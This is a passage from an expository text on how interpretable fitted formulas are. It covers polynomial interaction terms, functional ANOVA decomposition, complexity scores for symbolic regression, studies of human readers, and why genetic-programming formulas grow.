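y = 0.4(x₁ + 6.25)(x₂ − 3.75) + 10.375

This form shows where each variable's effect changes sign. When x₂ is 3.75, the output is 10.375 whatever x₁ is. Increasing x₁ raises the output when x₂ is above 3.75 and lowers it when x₂ is below. Likewise, increasing x₂ raises the output as long as x₁ is above −6.25. This is probably the best version for a reader who wants to know how the function behaves over its whole range. The shifted version is more convenient if x₂ is mostly near 5, because it gives the usual effect of x₁ directly. The original has little advantage beyond being the form in which software usually prints a polynomial.

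The usual measures of complexity also depend on how one writes the function. Factoring the original reduces its expression size from 15 to 11. *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (Kahlmeyer, Giesen and colleagues, 2025) gives a smaller example. If squaring counts as one operation, x⁴ + x³ takes five operations and x²(x² + x) takes four. Shifting the variables can also change the number of terms. If v is x₁ + 6.25 and w is x₂ − 3.75, the function is 0.4vw + 10.375, which has two terms instead of four. A penalty on the number of terms, such as Rudin recommends, would therefore be twice as large for one version of the same function as for the other, depending on where the analyst set each variable's zero point.

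The product's coefficient of 0.4 stays the same under all these shifts, but it would become 40 if x₁ were measured in hundreds. Whether there is an interaction at all depends on the scale of the output. Lengerich and colleagues discuss the puzzle that x₁x₂ is an interaction while log(x₁x₂) = log x₁ + log x₂ is not. Similarly, log(y − 10.375) is a sum of one function of x₁ and one of x₂, as long as both brackets in the factored version are positive.

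Professional researchers have trouble with models that contain product terms too. *Understanding Interaction Models* (Brambor, Clark and Golder, 2005) surveyed articles that used such terms in three leading political science journals from 1998 to 2002. It found that inferential errors were common and that only 10% of the articles followed its checklist for these models. One item warns against treating a variable's coefficient as its overall effect when the variable also appears in a product. An article could also fail the checklist in other ways, such as omitting a term, so the survey doesn't show how many researchers made this mistake.

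### Large coefficients that cancel

A large coefficient doesn't mean that a term matters much to the output either. Consider this polynomial for x between −1 and 1:

16x⁵ − 20x³ + 5x

The polynomial 16x⁵ − 20x³ + 5x stays between −1 and 1 when x is between −1 and 1, although its coefficients suggest outputs in the tens. The output stays small because the terms largely cancel. At x = 0.8, they are 5.24, −10.24 and 4, which add up to about −1.

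Simplifying a formula like 16x⁵ − 20x³ + 5x by judging its terms by their coefficients will damage it. For x between −1 and 1, the output also stays between −1 and 1, but removing 5x, the term with the smallest coefficient, lets it reach about 5.2 in size. Changing the 20 to 21 moves the output at x = 1 from 1 to 0. Just outside the interval, the terms no longer cancel as closely, and the output is already above 11 at x = 1.2. This is an extreme case, taken from the Chebyshev polynomials, whose leading coefficient doubles with each degree. The third-degree Chebyshev polynomial, 4x³ − 3x, behaves the same way but more mildly.

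In *Polynomial Regression as an Alternative to Neural Nets*, Cheng, Matloff and colleagues (2019) note that many statisticians advise against using polynomials above degree 2 or 3, partly because fitted values can become very large at the edges of the data.

### Polynomials with terms that do not overlap

Terms can cancel like this because powers of the same variable resemble each other. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the correlation between x and x³ is 0.92. Part of x³ is a straight upward trend, which the x term also supplies, so a reader cannot interpret the two coefficients separately.

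Orthogonal polynomials remove this overlap. Two functions are orthogonal for a given distribution of x if their product averages to zero. The Legendre polynomials are orthogonal when x is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The first four are 1, x, (3x² − 1)/2 and (5x³ − 3x)/2. Any cubic is a weighted sum of these four, so switching to them changes the coefficients but not the function. With enough evenly spread data, adding the cubic term to a fitted model leaves the other coefficients almost unchanged, and each term accounts for its own share of the variation in the output.

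Legendre polynomials are harder to picture than plain powers, because a reader has to imagine (5x³ − 3x)/2 instead of x³. Kimura and Tanaka (2020), in *New Perspective of Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, judge a model by how easily a person can predict what will happen when one of its parameters changes. They rank Fourier series, which are sums of waves, first, Legendre polynomials second and plain polynomials last. They reason that a wave of a given frequency is easy to imagine and a Legendre polynomial isn't, but they didn't test the ranking on anyone. Their argument also needs some care. Changing the coefficient of x³ in a plain polynomial changes the overall trend, since x³ equals 0.6x plus 0.4 times the Legendre polynomial of degree 3, but it doesn't alter the other terms.

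A sum of simple terms can still be hard to understand. Kahlmeyer and colleagues fitted data from a damped pendulum with e⁻ˣcos(6x) and with a sum of five cosines. Both formulas made good predictions beyond the data used for fitting. A reader can recognize the product as a swing that dies away, but can't see this from the five cosine coefficients, even though each belongs to a simple wave.

### Inputs that rise and fall together

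Correlation between powers of one variable is fairly easy to remove. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its correlation with x² is 0.97. The variance inflation factor is how many times larger the variance of an estimated coefficient is than it would be without the correlation. Here it is 16, above the 10 that Cheng and colleagues mention as a common threshold for concern. Subtracting 0.5 from x before squaring it reduces the factor to 1.

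Centring doesn't help when two different inputs are nearly copies of each other, like the floor area of a house and its number of rooms. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ never differ by more than half a unit in the data, and compare the four-term polynomial with this one:

y = 0.2x₁² + 0.2x₂² − 1.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ + 1

The two formulas differ by 0.2(x₁ − x₂)², which is at most 0.05 in such data, so a little noise could decide which one a fitting method returns. One has an interaction term where the other has squared terms, so a reader would draw quite different conclusions from each. Their predictions also differ greatly on unusual cases. For x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 2, the original gives 0.4 and the new one gives 7.6.

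*When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (2026) describes the same difficulty in neural models used to find interactions. When the inputs are strongly correlated, the data may not determine how many variables interact, and retraining the model from a different random start can produce a different result. Better notation can't solve this, because the data don't contain the needed information.

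### Choosing a population to fix the meaning

Even if the data determine the function, it can be written with many different sets of coefficients, and a reader has to choose which to read. The functional ANOVA, a method related to the analysis of variance in statistics, provides a way to choose. Given a distribution of inputs, it splits the function into a constant, a main effect for each variable, an interaction for each pair, and so on. Lengerich and colleagues define a pure interaction as variation in the outcome that no smaller set of variables can account for, so anything that one variable can explain alone goes into its main effect.

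When the inputs are independent, the calculation needs only averages. If x₁ and x₂ in the four-term polynomial are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 10, the constant is the average output, 16. Averaging over x₂ alone replaces it with its mean of 5 and gives 0.5x₁ + 13.5. Subtracting 16 gives the main effect of x₁, 0.5(x₁ − 5). The main effect of x₂ is calculated the same way, and the interaction is what remains of the polynomial after subtracting the constant and both main effects. The percentages below are shares of the variation in the output.

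| Spread of both inputs | Constant | Main effect of x₁ | Main effect of x₂ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 1 | −1.5x₁ (26%) | 2.5x₂ (73%) | 0.4x₁x₂ (0.6%) |
| 0 to 10 | 16 | 0.5(x₁ − 5) (1%) | 4.5(x₂ − 5) (93%) | 0.4(x₁ − 5)(x₂ − 5) (6%) |

In the first population, x₁ lowers the output on average and accounts for a quarter of the variation. In the second, it raises the output slightly and hardly matters. The decomposition resolves the contradiction between −1.5 and +0.5 by linking each number to a population. The main effects therefore depend on both the formula and the population, so they would change if a hospital used the same formula on a different group of patients.

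This decomposition also connects polynomials to SHAP, the post-hoc method that divides a prediction among the features. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generalized Functional ANOVA* that, when inputs are independent, a feature's SHAP value is its main effect plus an equal share of each interaction it is part of. At x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 2 in the second population, the main effect of x₁ is +1.5 and the interaction is −3.6, so the SHAP value of x₁ is 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3. The decomposition shows these two opposing contributions separately, while SHAP combines them into one number. The decomposition is itself a kind of post-hoc explanation, but its parts add up exactly to the original function, so it avoids Rudin's objection that an explanation must be wrong somewhere.

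With correlated inputs, centring no longer isolates the interaction. As *SAILS* (2026) sets out, the averages that have to vanish must then be weighted ones, for instance by how common each combination of inputs is. The results can be surprising. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ follow bell curves with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.5. When x₁ is high, x₂ tends to be high too, so part of their product behaves like the square of x₁. Writing u for x₁ − 5, the main effect of x₁ becomes:

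0.5u + 0.16(u² − 1)

This falls until x₁ is about 3.4 and then rises, although the formula contains no squares. Only 36% of the variation in the centred product is now pure interaction. At a correlation of 0.9, that share is about 1%, which is why interactions are hard to detect when inputs move together.

Lengerich and colleagues applied the method to models made of decision trees, where it moves averages out of a table of interactions and into the main effects until none are left. In one model of Californian house prices, the interaction between latitude and longitude seemed to put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. After purification this disappeared, and the high values turned out to come from Los Angeles and San Francisco. In models trained to imitate the COMPAS score, the strength of the main effects varied considerably with the distribution the researchers assumed.

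Somebody therefore has to choose that distribution. Lengerich and colleagues say the right one is the true distribution of the data, but admit that it is seldom known. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) uses the observed cases, which is a sensible default. Ferrere and colleagues prove that the decomposition is unique and stable for correlated inputs if every combination within the range has some minimum probability. Real tables often break this condition. For example, a housing table will have no tiny flats with ten bedrooms. According to *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026), when categorical data cover few of the possible combinations, the decomposition may not be unique, whatever the method.

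### Quadratics that people can read

None of this makes small polynomials unreadable. If typical values of both variables are about 5, the four-term polynomial becomes:

y = 16 + 0.5(x₁ − 5) + 4.5(x₂ − 5) + 0.4(x₁ − 5)(x₂ − 5)

Each number now means something. A typical case has an output of 16, and near it an extra unit of x₁ adds 0.5 and an extra unit of x₂ adds 4.5. The last coefficient means that each unit of x₂ adds 0.4 to the effect of x₁. A reader who dislikes algebra can look at three straight lines instead:

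| x₂ | Output | Effect of one more unit of x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 − 0.7x₁ | −0.7 |
| 5 | 13.5 + 0.5x₁ | +0.5 |
| 8 | 21 + 1.7x₁ | +1.7 |

A single graph of these lines shows nearly everything about the function. The lines would be misleading if the data contained no cases with x₂ near 8. They would also be misleading if the true effect of x₁ levelled off, because a product term forces that effect to change at a constant rate. The approach becomes harder to use with more variables, since people can keep only a few interacting variables in mind.

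It is less clear how often such a small formula is accurate enough. Cheng and colleagues found that polynomials, usually of degree 3 or less, predicted at least as well as neural networks on all the data sets they tried. Dubey and colleagues got mixed results. On the bird data, their second-degree polynomial was right 77.9% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a neural network and 74.5% for a linear model. On Californian house prices, its error was 0.647, compared with 0.501 for the neural network, and it caught up only when small neural networks transformed each feature first. Ferrere and colleagues observed that main effects and pairwise interactions often capture most of the variation in a model's output. But these components can have any shape, so a quadratic may not be accurate enough.

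### Tests on people

There seems to be no experiment in which people get the coefficients of a fitted polynomial and have to say how each input affects the output. Two studies come fairly close.

Dubey and colleagues recruited 150 people online for each version of their bird task. Participants saw eight pictures with explanations, four from each of two species. They then saw five new explanations without pictures and guessed which species the model had chosen for each. The researchers excluded anyone who got the first answer wrong and scored everyone else on the other four. With seven terms in each explanation, people were right 71% of the time for the polynomial, 67% for a linear model, and 65% for a neural network explained by LIME. The polynomial's advantage over each of the other two was statistically significant, though only barely for the linear model.

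This is good evidence that pairwise terms needn't confuse people, since about three of the seven terms in a typical polynomial explanation were pairs. But the participants never saw the polynomial. For each bird, the researchers had already multiplied the coefficients by the features and picked out the seven largest contributions, so participants didn't have to deal with the fact that x₁ can raise the output in one case and lower it in another. A pair also names two attributes, so the polynomial explanations contained more information. To check whether this mattered, the researchers varied the number of terms. Accuracy was highest at seven for both the polynomial and LIME, so the extra information is less likely to explain the whole difference.

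In Icke and Rosenberg's *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data* (2012), twenty people who had or were studying for graduate degrees saw formulas for ten seconds each, wrote each one down from memory, and rated how easy it was to understand. All twenty correctly reproduced 0.2t + uy, a small quadratic with one linear term and one product. Only two correctly reproduced tx + uy + zy + xu + tz, a sum of five products.

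Reproducing a formula mainly tests memory, which can be very different from understanding. Only one person correctly reproduced the linear formula 0.1t + 0.5u + 0.2z + 0.4y + 0.3x, and participants typically rated it harder to understand than the sum of five products. Yet each of its coefficients is the effect of one variable, whatever the values of the others, while in the sum of products the effect of t is x + z.

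## What makes one formula harder to understand than another?

A short formula can be harder to understand than a long one if it puts functions inside other functions or makes a reader consider several variables at once. The main evidence about notation is a 2020 survey by Virgolin and colleagues, who turned the answers into a score that anyone can calculate for a new formula. The score is more sensible than a count of symbols, but it is rough and doesn't account for what the symbols mean or who is reading them.

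### A survey of random formulas

The researchers generated 1,000 random formulas whose expression trees had a depth of at most four. The formulas used up to four variables, the whole numbers from 0 to 10, the constants 3.14 and 6.28, the four arithmetic operations, powers, square roots, sines and cosines. The researchers discarded uninteresting formulas, such as those with a constant output, as well as formulas whose outputs became enormous.

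The researchers sent the survey to students and staff at their own institutions and posted it on Twitter and on a Reddit forum for casual mathematics. In about 35 days, 334 people responded. Each answered eight questions, for a total of 2,672 answers. Half of the questions asked for a formula's output or its graph. For the question about (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14), the options were −410, −41, 410 and −20.5, so rough arithmetic was enough to choose between them.

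The other half were about how a formula behaves as one variable moves through an interval, such as the question about 5√sin(x − 3.14). Trying one value isn't enough to answer such a question, because this formula gives 3.5 at x = −0.5 but has no output at x = 0.5.

Every question had four possible answers, so a random guess would be right one time in four. Respondents also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. Virgolin and colleagues rescaled these ratings to run from 0 to 1, then multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence. If 80% of the answers about one type of formula were right and the average rating was 3, which rescales to 2/3, the score would be 0.8 × 2/3, or about 53%.

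Multiplying accuracy by confidence makes some sense, because someone who gets the right answer without believing it hasn't understood much. But a formula that everyone gets right with 50% confidence scores 50%, and so does a formula that everyone feels certain about but half get wrong. Misplaced certainty is a much bigger problem for anyone who relies on a model, and the combined score doesn't distinguish it from justified but weak confidence.

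### A score built from four counts

To find out what made formulas hard, Virgolin and colleagues described each one by four counts and fitted a linear model to the results:

score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × compositions

A higher score means the formula is easier to understand. Size is the number of nodes in the expression tree. Non-arithmetic operations are functions such as sines and square roots. A composition occurs when one of these functions acts directly on the output of another, as in sin(cos x). Only the longest unbroken run of compositions in the formula counts, as Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021) explain in *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)*.

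Adding "+ x" to a formula adds two nodes and one operation, which lowers the score by 0.9. Putting a sine around the whole formula lowers it by 4.1, or by 8.6 if the sine also lengthens the longest run of compositions. The larger drop is about the same as adding "+ x" nine or ten times.

The table gives the score for several formulas. In the last column, a function that stands alone counts as no composition.

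| Formula | Size | Operations | Non-arithmetic | Compositions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 78.0 |
| 50 + 3x₁ − 2x₂ | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 75.3 |
| 0.4x₁x₂ − 1.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ + 1 | 15 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 72.6 |
| (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14) | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 71.2 |
| f(x) + h(x)·g(x) | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 64.8 |
| Linear model with eight features | 33 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 64.5 |
| f(g(h(x))) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 57.6 |

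The formulas with f, g and h, which stand for any three non-arithmetic functions, come from de Franca and colleagues. They ranked the entries in their 2022 competition partly by size, then used this pair to point out a fault in doing so. The nested formula, f(g(h(x))), has half as many nodes as f(x) + h(x)·g(x), but they thought the longer one could be easier to reason about. The longer one is also easier according to the survey score. The published descriptions don't make clear whether a function standing alone should count as one composition instead of none. If it does, the scores become 53.1 and 60.3, still 7.2 points apart.

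This result depends on the penalty for compositions. Without it, the nested formula would score 66.6 and beat the longer one. Such a penalty makes sense because compositions are harder to work through. A reader can sketch f(x), g(x) and h(x) separately, then multiply two of the curves and add the third. With f(g(h(x))), the reader has to work out which values h produces, what g does to those values, and then what f does to the results.

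Nesting does not always make a formula hard to understand, though. If f, g and h all rise whenever their inputs rise, then f(g(h(x))) rises too, and a reader can see this at once. But f(x) + h(x)·g(x) need not rise, because a product of two rising functions can fall, as x·x does when x is negative. The nested formula ln √(eˣ) scores 57.6, although it equals x/2, which scores 78.0. The formula sin √(cos x) also scores 57.6, and it is undefined wherever the cosine is negative.

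### How reliable is the score?

Virgolin and colleagues grouped answers about formulas with the same four counts and dropped groups with fewer than ten answers, leaving 73 groups. The score accounted for about half of the variation between them, with an R² of 0.506 on the fitting data and 0.545 on held-out groups. The two figures are close, so the model, which has only four inputs, probably isn't overfitted.

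Part of the unexplained half must be noise. If the true share of correct answers for some kind of formula is 50%, a sample of ten answers will typically miss it by about 16 percentage points. But an R² for group averages is a poor guide to how well the score predicts whether one person will understand one formula. The score's average error was 26% even for the groups, so a gap of 7.2 points between two particular formulas is only weak evidence about which is harder.

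The researchers also combined the questions about outputs with the questions about behaviour, assuming that both measured interpretability equally well. These tasks can differ a lot in difficulty. Anyone with a calculator can find an output of sin √(cos x), but finding where it has no output takes some knowledge of cosines. The researchers published the answers, so someone else could fit a separate score for each task.

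They didn't separate respondents by expertise either, because there were too few respondents and their expertise was unevenly spread. People who answer eight questions about random formulas for no reward are presumably more comfortable with mathematics than most. The score may therefore overstate how understandable a formula is to a loan officer or a nurse, and the order of difficulty could well be different for them too.

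The scale also gives meaningless scores for large formulas. A tree of depth four has at most 31 nodes, but the full second-order polynomial in ten variables has 371 nodes and 185 operations. It would score −88, which is impossible for a share of correct answers multiplied by a confidence between 0 and 1.

### The score's own coefficients

The score is itself a short linear formula, and Virgolin and colleagues present it as interpretable. They call compositions the most important factor because they have the largest coefficient. But the four inputs overlap, since every sine counts as a node, an operation and a non-arithmetic operation.

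In fact the overlap is nearly complete. Suppose that a formula has b operations with two inputs, such as addition, and u operations with one input, such as a sine. Its tree then has b + 1 variables and constants at the ends, so its size is 2b + u + 1, and it has b + u operations. It follows that:

u = 2 × operations − size + 1

In a formula without powers, the operations with one input are exactly the non-arithmetic ones. The count of non-arithmetic operations then adds no information to the other two counts, and one can remove it from the score:

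score = 75.7 + 3.2 × size − 7.3 × operations − 4.5 × compositions

This version gives the same score as the original for every formula without powers, such as 57.6 for f(g(h(x))) and 64.8 for f(x) + h(x)·g(x). But size now has a positive coefficient, so a reader who took the coefficients one at a time would conclude that longer formulas are easier to understand. The researchers used an elastic net, a fitting method that keeps coefficients small, which probably explains why they got the more natural version.

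The coefficient of size can't be interpreted on its own, because a formula can't gain a node without a change in its operations or functions. The same problem arises with house prices when floor area and the number of rooms rise together. The total effect of a change to the formula is still meaningful. Adding "+ x" lowers the score by 0.9, and adding a sine lowers it by at least 4.1, whichever version is used.

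### Other measures of complexity

The usual measure is still expression size, sometimes transformed. De Franca and colleagues took the base-5 logarithm of the size, changed its sign and rounded it to one decimal place, so that formulas of similar size would get the same score. The nine-node linear formula for house prices and the ten-node formula with the cosine in its denominator both score −1.4.

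*A Comparison of Structural Complexity Metrics for Explainable Genetic Programming* (Brotto Rebuli, Giacobini and colleagues, 2023) lists several alternative measures of complexity. The depth of a tree is the number of steps from the top to the furthest end. Visitation length adds up the number of nodes on the path from the top to each node. Other measures weight each operation by its difficulty and add up the weights.

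*Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (Aldeia, 2025) describes a measure that multiplies weights instead. An operation's complexity is its own weight times the total complexity of its inputs, so a difficult function adds more complexity when its input is already complicated. The next table applies these measures to the pair from the competition, using invented weights of 1 for addition, 2 for multiplication and 3 for each of f, g and h. In the multiplied version, a variable has a complexity of 1.

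| Measure | f(g(h(x))) | f(x) + h(x)·g(x) | Harder formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 4 | 8 | f(x) + h(x)·g(x) |
| Depth | 3 | 3 | Neither |
| Visitation length | 10 | 22 | f(x) + h(x)·g(x) |
| Added weights | 9 | 12 | f(x) + h(x)·g(x) |
| Multiplied weights | 27 | 15 | f(g(h(x))) |
| Survey score (low means hard) | 57.6 | 64.8 | f(g(h(x))) |

If the weights are positive and added together, the nested formula always has a lower total than f(x) + h(x)·g(x), which contains the same three functions and two more operations. Multiplying the weights can reverse this, but the result then depends on how one groups the terms. If addition has a weight of 2, for example, a + (b + (c + d)) has a complexity of 22 and the equivalent (a + b) + (c + d) has a complexity of 16. Aldeia's remedy is to let a single addition have more than two inputs, which lowers both to 8. Researchers also have to choose the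 weights, and they choose differently.

In 2009, Vladislavleva and colleagues proposed a measure called the order of nonlinearity, which depends more on a function's shape than on its notation. As Aldeia describes it, the order is the lowest degree of polynomial that approximates the expression, and few researchers have adopted the measure. It rates x/2 and ln √(eˣ) as equally simple, which seems right, but it also rates x² as equal to a quadratic polynomial with 66 terms. The result also depends on the range of the input. A sine is almost a straight line close to zero but needs a high-degree polynomial over many waves, even though the extra waves don't make it harder to understand for people who know what a sine looks like.

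Description length, a measure from information theory, is the information needed to write down a formula plus the information needed to record its errors on the data. The best formula is the one with the smallest total. Aldeia notes that, as the data grow, this criterion increasingly favours accurate formulas over simple ones. That is a sensible way to avoid overfitting, but more data doesn't make a formula easier to follow.

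Brotto Rebuli and colleagues compared eight measures on six real data sets by using each as a second aim, alongside accuracy, in genetic programming. When they minimised only non-arithmetic operations or only compositions, the best formulas were too big to analyse. When they minimised size on data on aircraft wing noise, the best formula contained no input variables. On four of the six data sets, they preferred the formulas they got by treating the four counts in the survey score as separate aims. They judged the formulas themselves, by size, simplicity and accuracy, so the comparison did not test what readers understand.

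They also point out that the survey score doesn't account for the number of different variables or distinguish among arithmetic operations. The formulas x₁ + x₂ + x₁ + x₂ and x₁ / (x₂ / (x₁ + x₂)) both have seven nodes and three operations, so both score 76.2. The sum simplifies to 2(x₁ + x₂). The quotient becomes very large in magnitude when x₂ is close to zero and x₁ isn't, and raising x₁ can increase or decrease it, depending on the values of both variables.

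### Variables that a reader has to consider together

The number of symbols in a formula is at best an indirect measure of the mental work of reading it. *The Magical Mystery Four* argues that young adults can keep only three to five meaningful items in their central working memory, fewer than the seven that Rudin mentions. This limit applies to how much a reader has to combine in a single step. It doesn't apply directly to the length of a formula, because the reader can look back at what is written.

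In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and his colleagues asked people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions. In a three-way interaction, for example, a house's age might change the value of an extra square metre more in the city than in the countryside. The researchers chose interactions because people can't easily split them into smaller problems to solve one by one.

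The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students experienced with this kind of data. They were slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and did no better than chance with five-way interactions. The researchers concluded that people can process a structure of about four variables at most. According to the University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked, participants' confidence also fell, and people under such a load may simplify the task by leaving something out. People may be doing this when they read the coefficient of x₁ as the whole effect of x₁ in a polynomial with product terms, although the experiment didn't test that.

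The number of interacting variables can be very different from the number of variables. Compare these two formulas:

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅

The sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ and the product x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ both have nine nodes and score 75.3. In the sum, increasing any variable by one adds one to the output, so a reader can consider each variable separately. The product is a five-way interaction: increasing x₁ by one adds x₂x₃x₄x₅ to the output, so the effect of x₁ depends on the other four variables.

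Still, a reader who thinks in percentages can understand the product, because raising any one variable by 1% raises the output by 1%, whatever the other four are. Adding 1 to the product breaks this rule, though it lowers the survey score by only 0.9. The limit of about four variables therefore applies to the problem as the reader pictures it, and picturing it better can make a formula understandable again. Halford's participants had graphs, so they couldn't rearrange the algebra or hold two variables fixed in an equation while they studied the rest. A reader with paper and plenty of time should be able to handle more variables.

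### Meaning and familiarity

None of the counts depends on what the variables stand for. If x₁ is the floor area of a house and x₂ its age, x₁ + x₂ scores 78.0, while the price formula 50 + 3x₁ − 2x₂ scores only 75.3. But adding square metres to years gives a meaningless quantity, and the coefficients 3 and −2 convert both to money. Deleting them would improve the score but make the formula less useful to a buyer. An expression tree therefore can't show whether a formula meets Lipton's criterion of decomposability, which requires each part to have its own meaning.

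A formula is also easier to understand when it matches a pattern the reader knows. An engineer can treat the damped oscillation e⁻ˣcos(6x) as one item. The formula √(−x)·cos(6x) has the same tree with a square root in place of the exponential, so it gets the same score, 68.0, but it matches no well-known pattern and has no output when x is positive. Working memory holds a few meaningful items, and what counts as an item depends on the reader's training. A statistician may see one bell curve where a novice sees an exponential, a minus sign, a square and a division.

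The survey could hardly have measured any of this, since its formulas were random and its variables were bare letters. That was a reasonable way to isolate the effect of notation, but it means the score is most reliable for formulas that don't describe anything real. People who need to read fitted models may find them easier or harder than the score suggests.

### Differences between readers

In a 2021 paper, Virgolin and his co-authors showed 61 engineering students pairs of formulas from a search that was still running, and asked which formula in each pair was more interpretable. They trained a small neural network on each student's answers to learn that student's preferences. They then had each network rank the same 9,000 or so formulas and measured the distance between the rankings. The distance is 0 for identical rankings, 1 on average for unrelated ones and 1.5 for reversed ones.

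| Rankings compared | Average distance |
|---|---|
| One student's and another's | 0.13 |
| A student's and the 2020 survey score's | 0.20 |
| A student's and size's | 0.25 |

On average, the students agreed with one another more than with either standard measure, and they were somewhat closer to the survey score than to size. A few pairs of students disagreed strongly. The real differences may be larger than measured, because every network was trained on the survey score before any student had answered. The networks also received only six counts for each formula, so they couldn't learn a preference for, say, one familiar pattern over another. The students were also much alike, since all of them studied engineering and none knew what the variables meant.

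Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models*, examined how such differences would affect accuracy. They simulated one reader who cared only about size, one who followed the survey score, and one who had a separate dislike for each symbol at each position in the tree. They compared the formulas found for these readers on two data sets, at five trade-offs between accuracy and simplicity. Accuracy on held-out test data differed significantly between the readers in seven of the ten comparisons. Someone with unusual tastes may therefore have to accept a less accurate formula or let the search run longer.

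Learning the tastes of real people was harder. Nadizar and colleagues asked 42 students to compare formulas, and most gave no more than about 50 answers per data set, which was too few for the networks to learn from. In a final blind comparison, the students on average preferred formulas the researchers had found using size or the survey score over those meant to match their own tastes. Students who had given many answers tended to prefer the personal formulas, though they may just have been more interested in the task.

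These studies recorded which formula people called more interpretable but did not test whether they could use it. Preference can differ from understanding, as it did for the people who relied more on an easy-looking score and made worse mistakes with it. De Franca and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked an infectious-disease expert to rate, from 1 to 5, her trust in formulas for predicting COVID-19 cases, hospital admissions and deaths. She saw each formula together with its accuracy, its simplicity score and plots of its predictions, so her ratings are useful for choosing a model but can't show how much the formula itself contributed to her trust. The organisers added that even an expert first has to decide what an interpretable model would be.

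The evidence that some formulas are harder to understand than others is currently stronger than the evidence that different readers need different measures of difficulty. If the reader is known, though, it takes little effort to show that person two or three candidate formulas and ask what each one predicts when an input changes.

### The measures that researchers use now

Researchers have mostly kept to simpler measures, but they don't agree on which one to use. Aldeia's 2025 review found that they usually count the symbols in the expression tree, and that they use "size", "complexity" and "simplicity" interchangeably but calculate them in different ways. Aldeia's own benchmark plots accuracy against model size. *Interpretable Non-linear Survival Analysis* (2025), which uses formulas to predict how long patients will survive, compares models by their accuracy relative to the number of dimensions,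 a term that usually means distinct input variables. By that measure, x₁ + x₂ and the formula with the cosine in its denominator are equally complex. In 2026, Billa and colleagues capped the size of their formulas.

A formula's size is easy to compute, needs no survey, and allows comparison with older results as long as everyone counts in the same way. It works tolerably well for comparing formulas of one kind, such as linear models, where more nodes simply mean more terms. It becomes misleading when formulas contain different functions, as they normally do in symbolic regression. Reporting the longest run of compositions and the largest number of interacting variables alongside size would take one more line in a table.

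## Why do evolved formulas grow, and how can their complexity be managed?

Evolved formulas grow because genetic programming adds pieces more easily than it removes them, and because a useless piece doesn't lower a formula's score unless the search penalises size. Researchers have found several ways to keep formulas short, some with little or no loss of accuracy. They have tested far less often whether people understand the shorter formulas better.

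### One generation of genetic programming

Suppose that x takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 and that the targets are 1.1, 1.9, 5.1 and 9.9. These invented targets are x² + 1 with a measurement error of 0.1 up or down, but the search program has only the numbers. Its population of random formulas happens to include 2x + 1 and x(x − 1):

```
   2x + 1             x(x − 1)

      +                   ×
    /   \               /   \
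   ×     1            [x]    −
  / \                       / \
[2]  x                     x   1
```

The program first evaluates every formula on the data. The formula 2x + 1 gives 1, 3, 5 and 7, for an average squared error of 2.41. The formula x(x − 1) gives 0, 0, 2 and 6, for an error of 7.41. Many modern programs also adjust the constants in each formula at this stage.

The program then selects parents, often by tournament, in which it draws a few formulas at random and picks the one with the lowest error. Suppose both formulas above win their tournaments.

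Subtree crossover then cuts a branch from each parent and swaps the two. Swapping the branches in square brackets produces x·x + 1, whose error of 0.01 is far better than either parent's, and 2(x − 1), whose error of 14.41 is far worse. However, De França and Kronberger (2025), in *Improving Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression with Equality Graphs*, cite an experiment in which over 75% of crossovers had no immediately useful effect on what the formula computed.

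Finally, mutation replaces a random node or branch with a new one. Changing the plus in x·x + 1 to a minus would raise the error from 0.01 to 4.01. Replacing the 1 with 1 + (x − x) would leave the error unchanged and add four nodes. The children then form the next generation. For their 2020 paper, Virgolin and colleagues evolved a population of 1,000 formulas for 100 generations.

### Why the trees grow

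Researchers call growth without a matching improvement "bloat". Part of it is code with no effect, such as the x − x above. A search that selects only for low error scores x·x + 1 and x·x + 1 + (x − x) the same. Such code is often harder to spot. *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression* (de Franca and Kronberger, 2025) gives the example 2x₁ + x₁(x₂/x₂ − 1), which equals 2x₁ wherever x₂ isn't zero.

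Useless code can help a formula's descendants survive. Suppose a formula adds a term 0 × (…), with a long expression in the brackets. Crossover inside the brackets doesn't change the formula's output, but crossover in the working part usually makes it less accurate. The longer the useless part, the more likely a child is to keep its parent's accuracy.

Researchers disagree about whether this redundancy is bad for the search. An inactive piece may become useful after a later change, and having many versions of the same formula gives the program more routes to a better one. But redundancy also wastes a lot of time. De Franca and Kronberger cite a finding that up to 60% of the formulas a search evaluated were equivalent to ones it had already tried, even when the formulas had fewer than 15 symbols.

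The other part of bloat does reduce the error, but only slightly. Adding a cosine to the best formula above gives:

x·x + 1 + 0.1cos(3.14x)

This formula matches all four targets almost exactly, because the cosine alternates between 1 and −1 as the measurement errors alternate in sign. The search has added seven nodes that only reproduce noise. If someone measured the same four cases again, with new errors of the same size, the longer formula's expected error would be 0.02, twice that of x·x + 1.

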